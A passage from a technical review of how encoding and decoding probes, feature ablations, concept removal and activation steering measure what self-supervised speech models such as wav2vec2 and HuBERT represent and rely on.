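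The acoustic set of Shen and colleagues has a similar problem. It describes the overall shape of the spectrum partly with only four mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). *Phone and speaker spatial organization in self-supervised speech representations* (Riera, Cerdeiro and colleagues, 2023) used 13, along with measures of how they change over time. The acoustic set also includes the frequencies, bandwidths and amplitudes of three vocal tract resonances. Still, if it misses some spectral detail that differs between phones, the analysis will attribute the contribution of that detail to the phone probabilities. Adding more coefficients would show whether the phonetic gap shrinks.

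### What speaker labels can stand for

If the probe omits a property that correlates with one of its feature sets, that feature set will explain some of the variance due to the property, so the omission does not always add to the unexplained variance. Speaker labels are especially likely to absorb variance in this way, because they let the regression predict anything that stays the same across one person's recordings, including the voice, the microphone, the room and any constant background noise.

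The acoustic measurements cannot account for much of this, because each describes only about 20 milliseconds of sound. This helps explain why they identify the speaker only 6.1% of the time. The pitch of one frame depends on both the voice and the intonation, whereas average pitch over an utterance depends more on the voice. If an analyst added utterance averages to the acoustic set, the gap for speaker labels would probably shrink. If it fell from 0.04 to 0.01, then 0.04 would be what speaker labels add to momentary acoustics, and 0.01 would be what they add to momentary and long-term acoustics combined. Neither would be the true contribution of the speaker, since average pitch is part of what makes a voice recognisable.

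Separating the voice from the recording conditions is harder. Adding a label for each audiobook chapter would not work. Each chapter has one reader, so the chapter labels would already determine the speaker, and the gap for speaker labels would fall to about zero. The analyst could start with speaker labels and measure how much the chapter labels add. This would pick up conditions that change between chapters, but not a microphone that the reader used throughout. Researchers need recordings of the same people on several devices to isolate the microphone's effect.

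### Rescaling one unit

Rescaling a unit can also change explained variance without changing the network's output. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units, A and B, each with a variance of 1, and the next layer computes 3A + 2B. Phone labels predict A perfectly and speaker labels predict B perfectly, so each set explains 50% of the variance. Multiplying A by 10 and reducing its weight in the next layer from 3 to 0.3 leaves the sum unchanged but raises A's variance to 100. Phone labels then explain 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance, and speaker labels explain about 1%.

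Multiplying A by 10 does not affect a linear decoding probe without a penalty on its weights, because dividing the probe's weight for A by 10 gives the same predictions. A ridge probe may change slightly, since the penalty on the smaller weight is only a hundredth as large.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) describes the general case. Multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, preserves the output. The matrix can mix units as well as rescale them.

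The effect on R² depends on how the analyst combines the units. If unit j has variance vⱼ and the features explain a share R²ⱼ of it, two common choices are

pooled R² = Σ vⱼR²ⱼ / Σ vⱼ

equal-weight R² = Σ R²ⱼ / (number of units).

A third option is whitening, which converts the activations into uncorrelated directions, each with a variance of 1. The table gives the share of variance that phones explain in the example. The last column also mixes the rescaled units, replacing them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2.

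| Method | Original units | A multiplied by 10 | Rescaled and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 50% | 99% | 99% |
| Equal weight | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| Whitened | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Equal weighting corrects for rescaled units but not for mixed ones. Whitening corrects for both, but it counts a direction that hardly varies as much as one that varies a lot. Kornblith and colleagues argue against ignoring scale in this way, because gradient descent, the usual training method, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar high-variance directions. On this view, the 99% describes something real about the rescaled layer, even though rescaling didn't change the output.

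Shen and colleagues do not state how they combined the units or whether they standardised the activations (scaled each unit to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1). Their formula, SSres / SStot, suggests pooling. But they fitted the probe with scikit-learn, whose documentation lists equal weighting as the default for *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*. The scoring method built into scikit-learn's regressors has used the same default since version 0.23. Multiplying one unit's activations by 10 could change their results only if they pooled raw activations.

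### How far layer normalization helps

Real speech models restrict this kind of rescaling through layer normalization, introduced in *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016). For each frame, the network subtracts the mean of the layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each unit by its own learned gain and adds a learned constant. Multiplying all the units by 10 before this step does not change the result, but multiplying only one of them changes the whole vector, because all the units share the same mean and standard deviation.

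However, the gain is applied after the normalization, so it could still make one unit much larger than the others. In the base wav2vec2 model, as implemented in the audio library torchaudio, each layer ends with a normalization. The next layer adds this output directly to the result of its self-attention, with no weights in between, and normalizes the sum. Changing the next layer's weights therefore cannot generally undo a change in one unit's gain.

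Layer 12 is different because no transformer layer follows it. In the ASR-tuned model, its output goes to the layer that produces letters. Multiplying one unit's gain and constant in layer 12 by 10 and dividing the corresponding weights in the letter layer by 10 would leave the transcripts unchanged. Comparing one feature set across models avoids the problem of unequal sizes, but the models could still differ in scale in this way.

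Hugging Face's *Wav2Vec2* documentation describes a variant that normalises before the attention step instead of after it, and torchaudio's code lists this as the usual setting for the large architecture. This variant does not normalise the outputs of its layers, so the activations of individual units can become very large.

Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, studied XLSR-53, a 24-layer wav2vec2 model trained on 53 languages, and found a unit with a much larger average value than the others. At layer 12, the largest average was 90, the second largest was 15 and the median was 0.9. At layer 22, the largest was 27,151. A unit's average does not affect R², but the spread of the largest unit also grew, from 9,116 at layer 12 to about 129 million at layer 22. (The paper calls these figures standard deviations,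 but their size suggests variances.) At layer 24 the largest average was only 2, probably because this architecture normalizes once more after its last layer.

Suppose one of a layer's 1,024 units holds 90% of the variance. A feature set that predicts this unit perfectly and the others not at all has a pooled R² of 0.90 but an equal-weight R² of about 0.001. If Shen and colleagues pooled the units, a few high-variance units could have caused the sharp fall in unexplained variance that they saw in the last two layers of the large wav2vec2, though this is only a guess.

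*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that one to three units often dominate similarity measures in text models, and that these are not the units that matter most to the model's behaviour. Standardising the activations corrected for their dominance.

Standardising can also shift the balance between phones and speakers. Riera and colleagues averaged the frames of each phone in six speech models and measured whether sounds of the same class lie closer together than sounds of different classes. Phones clustered more strongly than speakers in every model, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' ranking for wav2vec2-base. Standardising each dimension made speakers cluster slightly better and phones less well. This suggests that the choice of scale tends to favour either phones or speakers, although clustering is not the same as explained variance.

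An analyst can check for such effects with little extra work by reporting both pooled and equal-weight R², along with the share of variance in the few highest-variance units. If phones have a higher R² than speakers on both versions, a few high-variance units are unlikely to be the reason.

### Curved relationships and penalties

Ridge regression fits only straight-line relationships between each feature and each unit. Suppose a unit has the value 1 when pitch is low or high and 0 when it is in the middle, and the three pitches are evenly spaced and equally common. A linear regression on pitch explains none of the unit's variance, but adding the square of pitch explains all of it. Without the squared term, speaker labels might explain some of the variance, because the unit's average value would be higher for people with unusually low or high voices. The regression would then attribute an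 effect of pitch to the speaker.

Analysts can test for this by repeating the ablations with squares and products of features added, or with a small neural network as the encoding probe. Shen and colleagues accept that a nonlinear probe might leave less variance unexplained, but chose a linear one because it is easier to interpret. A flexible probe may also extract more from a rich feature set than from a simple one, which would worsen the problem of unequal sizes.

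The probe's single penalty on large weights can also shrink the effects of some feature sets more than others. For a one-hot label that applies to n training frames, a penalty of α multiplies the estimated effect by roughly n/(n + α). The 251 speakers have about 730 training frames each, so a penalty of 1,000 would shrink their effects to 42% of their size. The effect of a label that applies to a tenth of all frames would keep 95% of its size. Cross-validation should avoid penalties that make overall predictions much worse, but reporting the chosen value would let readers judge whether it reduced the measured contribution of the speaker labels.

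### Single frames or whole words

Averaging frames before fitting the probe favours properties that last longer. Suppose differences between words account for 10 of a layer's total variance of 100, and changes between frames within a word account for the other 90. Even a perfect description of the words can then explain only 10% of the variance in single frames. If the analyst averages 15 frames per word, and the changes are independent from frame to frame, their variance falls to 90/15 = 6. The same description now explains 10/16, or about 63%. Neighbouring frames are similar, so the real increase would be smaller, but averaging could still move words above phones in the ranking.

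Shen and colleagues avoid averaging over words partly because it imposes a unit borrowed from text, but they acknowledge that probing single frames may understate structure that spans longer stretches of speech. An analyst interested in syntax could run the probe on both frames and word averages, but should compare only results that use the same unit.

### Audiobooks and other speech

The share of variance a factor explains also depends on what varies in the recordings. If every frame came from one reader, speaker labels would explain none of the variance, however strongly the model encodes voices. Suppose speakers account for 5% of the variance in a varied group. If the variance between speakers were half as large in a group with more similar voices, and nothing else changed, their share would fall to 2.5/97.5 = 2.6%.

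Removing silent frames, as Shen and colleagues did, probably also lowers the measured contribution of acoustics. Silence is easy to distinguish from speech by loudness, and it probably produces very different vectors.

Conversation has more hesitations, interruptions and slurred sounds than the audiobooks in their experiments, and often more background noise. These differences would add variance that none of the five feature sets describes directly, and could make the phone probabilities and word boundaries less accurate. The phonetic contribution might then fall even if the model represents phones just as well. Repeating the analysis on recorded conversations, with the same number of speakers and the same rule for silence, would show how much the rankings depend on read speech.

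## Does explained variance show what a model relies on?

Neither high nor low explained variance shows whether a model relies on a property. For example, a feature can account for about 5% of the variance in a layer and still determine one of a network's two outputs. To find out what a model relies on, researchers have to change the property inside the model and check whether the output changes.

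Neuroscientists often include this requirement in their definition of "representation". For Kriegeskorte and Douglas, a pattern of brain activity represents something only if it serves to pass that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) likewise treats information and use as separate criteria. Speech researchers call any vector of activations a representation, whether or not later layers use the information in it. Decoding and encoding probes test only for information, because they measure how activations vary with known properties.

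### A feature that matters but explains little

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied networks trained on tasks they had designed, so they knew which features each network had to compute. In the simplest experiment, a small network answered two yes/no questions about a string of zeros and ones. The easy question was whether one particular digit was 1, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other digits were 1. None of these four digits helps by itself, because the answer depends equally on the other three. After training, the network answered both questions perfectly on new strings.

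The researchers then predicted the activations of the last hidden layer from each answer, as an encoding probe does. The two answers were statistically independent, so they had no shared variance to divide. *Representation biases*, the follow-up by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. Yet the output layer computes both answers from this hidden layer with a linear classifier, so a linear decoding probe could also get both right every time.

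To check that the network used what the regression had found, Lampinen and colleagues computed a difference vector for each feature by subtracting the predicted activations for "no" from those for "yes". They added multiples of a vector to the network's activations, or subtracted them, and let the network finish its computation. Shifting the activations along the easy feature's vector reversed every answer to the easy question and none to the hard one. Shifts along the hard feature's vector reversed only the hard answers, and all of them, unless the shift was extremely large. Reversing the hard answers also took a much smaller shift than reversing the easy ones.

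The push is smaller because the share of variance is smaller. Variance grows with the square of the distance between the average activations for "yes" and "no", so shares of 50% and 5% mean that these averages are only about a third (1/√10) as far apart for the hard question as for the easy one. A low share of variance can therefore mean that a small change in the activations is enough to change the output.

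An analyst who looked only at the largest directions of variance would miss the hard feature. When the researchers kept only the layer's top two principal components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but no better than chance on the hard one. The network needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature.

### Why some features take up more variance

The gap is partly due to the order of learning. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but the variance due to that feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was improving on the hard question. Training the network on the hard question first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

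A second cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, to tell whether exactly one of X and Y is true, it could detect "X or Y" and rule out "both", or detect "X without Y" and "Y without X" separately. These intermediate steps add variance that a regression on the final answer doesn't capture. Lampinen and colleagues therefore repeated the regression with a separate label for each combination of the four relevant inputs. This eliminated the gap when the network had learned the hard feature first, but made little difference when it had learned both features together.

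Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. The researchers suggest that common features are learned earlier because they get more training updates. Part of the effect is arithmetic, because the same difference between the averages for examples with and without the feature produces only 36% as much variance for the rarer feature.

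Finally, features with more possible values tended to explain more variance near the output. In transformers trained to answer questions about English sentences, a noun's identity explained more variance than whether it was singular or plural. This may partly explain why speaker labels dominated the top layers of the SID-tuned wav2vec2 that Shen and colleagues studied, since that model had to choose among many speakers.

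Networks sometimes represented the harder feature more strongly. Image networks usually represented colour, which was easier to learn, more strongly than shape. But ResNets, whose residual connections add a layer's input to its output, represented shape more strongly. When the researchers added two more objects to each picture, ResNets represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Dropout during training could also make the simple networks represent the harder feature slightly more strongly than the easier one. This happened with Adam and some other common training algorithms, at moderate dropout rates and only once training had fully converged.

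These experiments trained small networks to output each feature in artificial tasks. Wav2vec2 learns by identifying masked sound and isn't trained to output features such as the subject of a sentence. The experiments disprove the general rule that a feature is unimportant if it explains little variance, but they don't show how often the rule fails in speech models.

They also don't show which speech properties the encoding probe would underestimate. In two of the experiments with transformers, sentence structure explained more variance than simpler features at the end of the encoder, the part that processes the input. In speech models, acoustics might still explain more variance than their role justifies, because they are easier to compute than syntax and the Dutch models of de Heer Kloots and colleagues learned them much earlier. The size of any such bias in wav2vec2 is unknown.

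### Variance that does not affect the output

The opposite error is to assume that a property must matter because it explains a lot. Weichwald and Grosse-Wentrup constructed an imaginary experiment on how well people perform a movement task. They specified how four brain variables affect performance, then calculated the weights that encoding and decoding regressions would find with unlimited data:

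| | Variable 1 | Variable 2 | Variable 3 | Variable 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect on performance | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Encoding weight | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −2.4 |
| Decoding weight | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Variable 4 has the largest encoding weight, but changing it would not affect performance. Two variables that do affect performance have decoding weights of zero. These weights are slopes rather than shares of variance, but explained variance has the same weakness because it also measures only how two things vary together.

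*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) estimates the importance of units in trained networks by disabling them. It reports that many units had high activations but low importance for the task. High activation isn't the same as high explained variance, but either can mislead an analyst about what a model relies on.

### Removing a property

The most direct test of whether a model relies on a property is to delete it and see whether the output gets worse. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, did this with the speaker's gender in the large ASR-tuned versions of wav2vec2 and HuBERT. They used LEACE, which makes the average representation the same for men and women while changing the representations as little as possible. No linear probe can then predict gender better than chance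 on the data used to fit LEACE. They applied it after each layer in turn, because a later layer might otherwise recover gender from what remained.

They compared the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words per 100 words spoken, before and after the removal:

| Recogniser | Recordings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2 | LibriSpeech | 2.76 | 2.77 |
| wav2vec2 | TIMIT | 23.96 | 24.18 |
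| HuBERT | LibriSpeech | 2.07 | 2.90 |
| HuBERT | TIMIT | 19.23 | 21.57 |

Krishnan and colleagues describe the impact as minimal. That is fair for wav2vec2, but HuBERT made 40% more errors on LibriSpeech.

Neither result shows whether the recogniser uses gender. In wav2vec2, the early layers recovered gender almost completely after each removal, partly from nonlinear traces that LEACE leaves in place, so they may have had access to gender throughout. The evidence that wav2vec2 can work without gender is strongest in the last two layers, the only ones that failed to recover it.

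HuBERT's extra errors could mean that it relies on gender, but deleting the gender direction may also have removed other information. Men and women differ in average pitch, for example, so the direction probably also carried some of the pitch differences among speakers of the same gender. Deleting a direction fitted to randomly assigned gender labels would show how much damage the procedure does by itself. Krishnan and colleagues do not report this control.

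Removing a property can leave some of it behind or take other information with it. *Do speech foundation models really learn words?* discusses both risks for residualization. Leaving some behind mattered more there, because removing too much would only make it harder to find words in what was left. In a study of what a model relies on, removing too much is just as serious, because any extra errors would wrongly count as evidence that the model uses the property. The paper also warns against using explained variance to choose what to delete. Deleting the directions in which speakers differ most may leave speaker information that a probe can still find in directions with little variance.

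### Steering a recogniser

Steering changes a property instead of deleting it. The researcher adds a fixed vector v to every frame at one layer,

h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original representation and α sets the strength of the push. Removal tests whether the model can do without a property, while steering tests whether the output changes when the property appears to have a different value.

Bourrel and colleagues steered Whisper-medium and the large versions of HuBERT and wav2vec2. Linear probes had decoded speaker sex from all three, with best macro-F1 scores from 0.924 to 0.941. For each model, they took pairs of groups with different error rates, such as men and women or Spanish and English native speakers, and pushed the representations of the group with more errors towards those of the other group. To do this, they used either the difference between the two groups' average representations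 or the weights of a probe.

After trying many layers, strengths and groups, the researchers selected 22 settings for closer study. The largest reduction in word error was 0.684 percentage points, which came from steering Spanish speakers towards English ones in HuBERT and was based on only 36 recordings. The gap between those groups was 8.662 points. In nine of the 22 settings, the 95% confidence interval for the change in word error was entirely below zero, but even these results may overstate the improvement because the researchers chose the settings after seeing earlier results.

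Steering often affected a probe far more than it affected the transcripts. In one Whisper setting, the share of men's recordings that a probe on the next layer classified as female rose from 5.52% to 99.87%. Word error fell by 0.237 points, a small change but about a third of the original gap between men and women (0.764 points). In the wav2vec2 setting described earlier, where the share rose just as high, word error increased by 0.118 points, which could be due to chance. By the last layer, steering had almost no effect on the probe, which classified 39.67% of the recordings as female without steering and 40.56% with it.

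Probe accuracy also did not reliably predict where steering would help. For speaker sex in Whisper, the probe was most accurate at layer 9, but steering helped most at layer 23, and the rank correlation between probe accuracy and steering benefit across layers was 0.004. For age in HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64, with the probe most accurate at layer 13 and steering most helpful at layer 12.

The study did not measure explained variance, so it tests only whether the model uses properties that can be decoded from it. Its test was also stricter than necessary for showing use, because a property could influence the transcripts even if no fixed shift in the model's representations improved them.

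### Cases where steering works

Other researchers have changed a recogniser's output substantially by steering. Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences when the recording contains only noise or music. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They used a linear classifier to find the features that best predicted these false transcripts, then pushed those features in the opposite direction. The share of recordings without speech that Whisper treated as speech fell from 72.63% to 14.11% in the small model and from 86.88% to 27.33% in a large one, while accuracy on real speech fell slightly.

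Their classifier learned to predict whether Whisper would produce a false transcript, so its labels depended on the model's output. This gave it an advantage over a probe for speaker sex, whose labels come from the speaker and may describe something the recogniser does not use.

Steering along a speaker-linked direction can also have a large effect. Sun, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models*, tested Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech. They compared accented and standard recordings of the same sentences and added the average difference to one layer of the model's speech encoder. On 200 recordings of Scottish speakers, word error fell from 26.72% to 6.80%. Half of these were recordings the unmodified model had transcribed with errors, so the drop would probably be smaller on ordinary speech. They also appear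 to have chosen the best of 32 layers and four steering strengths using the same recordings.

Pushes at the middle layers improved the transcripts most, although a separate analysis had found that pushes at later layers made accented representations more like standard ones. As in the study by Bourrel and colleagues, a larger effect on the representations did not mean a larger improvement in the transcripts.

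### Collateral damage and hidden causes

Steering a network strongly enough in almost any direction will disrupt it. When Sun and colleagues steered the last layer of the speech encoder, errors rose sharply for every accent. Results from that layer alone don't show that the model depends heavily on accent there, because the steering may have produced vectors that the language model could not interpret.

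Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show how to control for this, using a text model that had to answer "True" or "False". They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by their alignment with a truth probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. Removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the reversals did not come from a general breakdown. Bourrel and colleagues did not systematically include random directions, which they list as a limitation.

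The same experiment also shows that a small part of a representation can matter. Removing the features on both lists took away only 5.7% of the activation vector's length on average.

Even a well-controlled intervention tests only the directions a researcher thinks to try. Lampinen and colleagues point out in their 2025 follow-up that researchers usually find these directions with regression, clustering or principal components, all of which favour high-variance structure. Researchers may therefore confirm that one direction affects the output and never test a lower-variance one that also does. Pushing hard along one direction can also override other causes. If a recogniser had two separate cues for telling "d" from "t", a large push on one could determine the output by itself and make the other seem irrelevant. Conversely, deleting one cue might change nothing as long as the other remained,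 which would make the deleted cue seem irrelevant.

A failed probe doesn't prove that a model lacks or ignores a property, because a system could in principle use a property that neither kind of probe can find. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The activations of a model that worked this way would look meaningless at every step, even though the final answer depended on what they encoded. Such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes, and there is no sign that speech models do anything so extreme.

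### Where variance is the relevant quantity

For some uses of a speech model, explained variance is exactly what matters. Many systems convert speech into discrete units by clustering frames with the k-means algorithm, which looks for a fixed number of clusters that minimize the sum of squared distances between the frames and their cluster averages. That sum is also the squared error of an encoding probe whose only input is the cluster label, so k-means searches for the labels with the highest explained variance.

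Suppose a layer represents frames from two voices and two phones, with every combination equally common. The voices are 6 apart in one direction, the phones are 2 apart in a perpendicular direction, and there is no other variation. Voice accounts for a variance of 9 and phone for 1. The best two-cluster solution sorts the frames by voice, although a linear probe could identify the phone every time.

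HuBERT's second training round uses such clusters as its targets, so the high-variance structure in the clustered layer directly influences what the next network learns. But the clusters do not neatly separate phonetic information from speaker information. In *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units*, Yeh and Tang (2024) found considerable speaker information in units derived from HuBERT, and considerable phonetic information in what the units left out.

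Changing the variance can improve the units. *Discrete Speech Unit Extraction via Independent Component Analysis* (2025) notes that giving every dimension the same variance before clustering is known to help. In *Self-Supervised Syllable Discovery Based on Speaker-Disentangled HuBERT* (2024), training that reduced speaker information produced better syllable units. Removing phonemes changed the results of word discovery in a similar way.

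Similarity search also depends on variance, as the comparison of near-homophones with synonyms showed. The average squared distance between two randomly chosen frames is twice the total variance. If properties have independent, additive effects, a property that explains 5% of the variance therefore contributes 5% of that distance.

Cox and Barker (2026), in *Learning task-specific subspaces via interventional post-training of speech foundation models*, tested whether a plain comparison of two vectors can tell if two recordings have the same speaker. They averaged the last layer's frames over each recording and measured how similar the averages were. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally frequent, and guessing gives 50%. They also trained a small network on synthetic speech from 32 voices to extract a part of the representation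 specific to the speaker, and repeated the comparison using only that part:

| Model | Full representation | Speaker part only |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec2-base | 45.5% | 36.8% |
| HuBERT-base | 36.4% | 27.2% |
| WavLM-base | 38.7% | 24.7% |

The comparison was barely better than guessing for wav2vec2-base, although the probe of Shen and colleagues identified speakers most accurately from the same layer. The two tests used different recordings, and the probe had trained on the speakers it identified. But the speaker part improved the results for all three models, so the full representations contained speaker information that the plain comparison did not use. An earlier study had reduced WavLM's error rate to 4.69% with a larger network trained on 1,211 real speakers.
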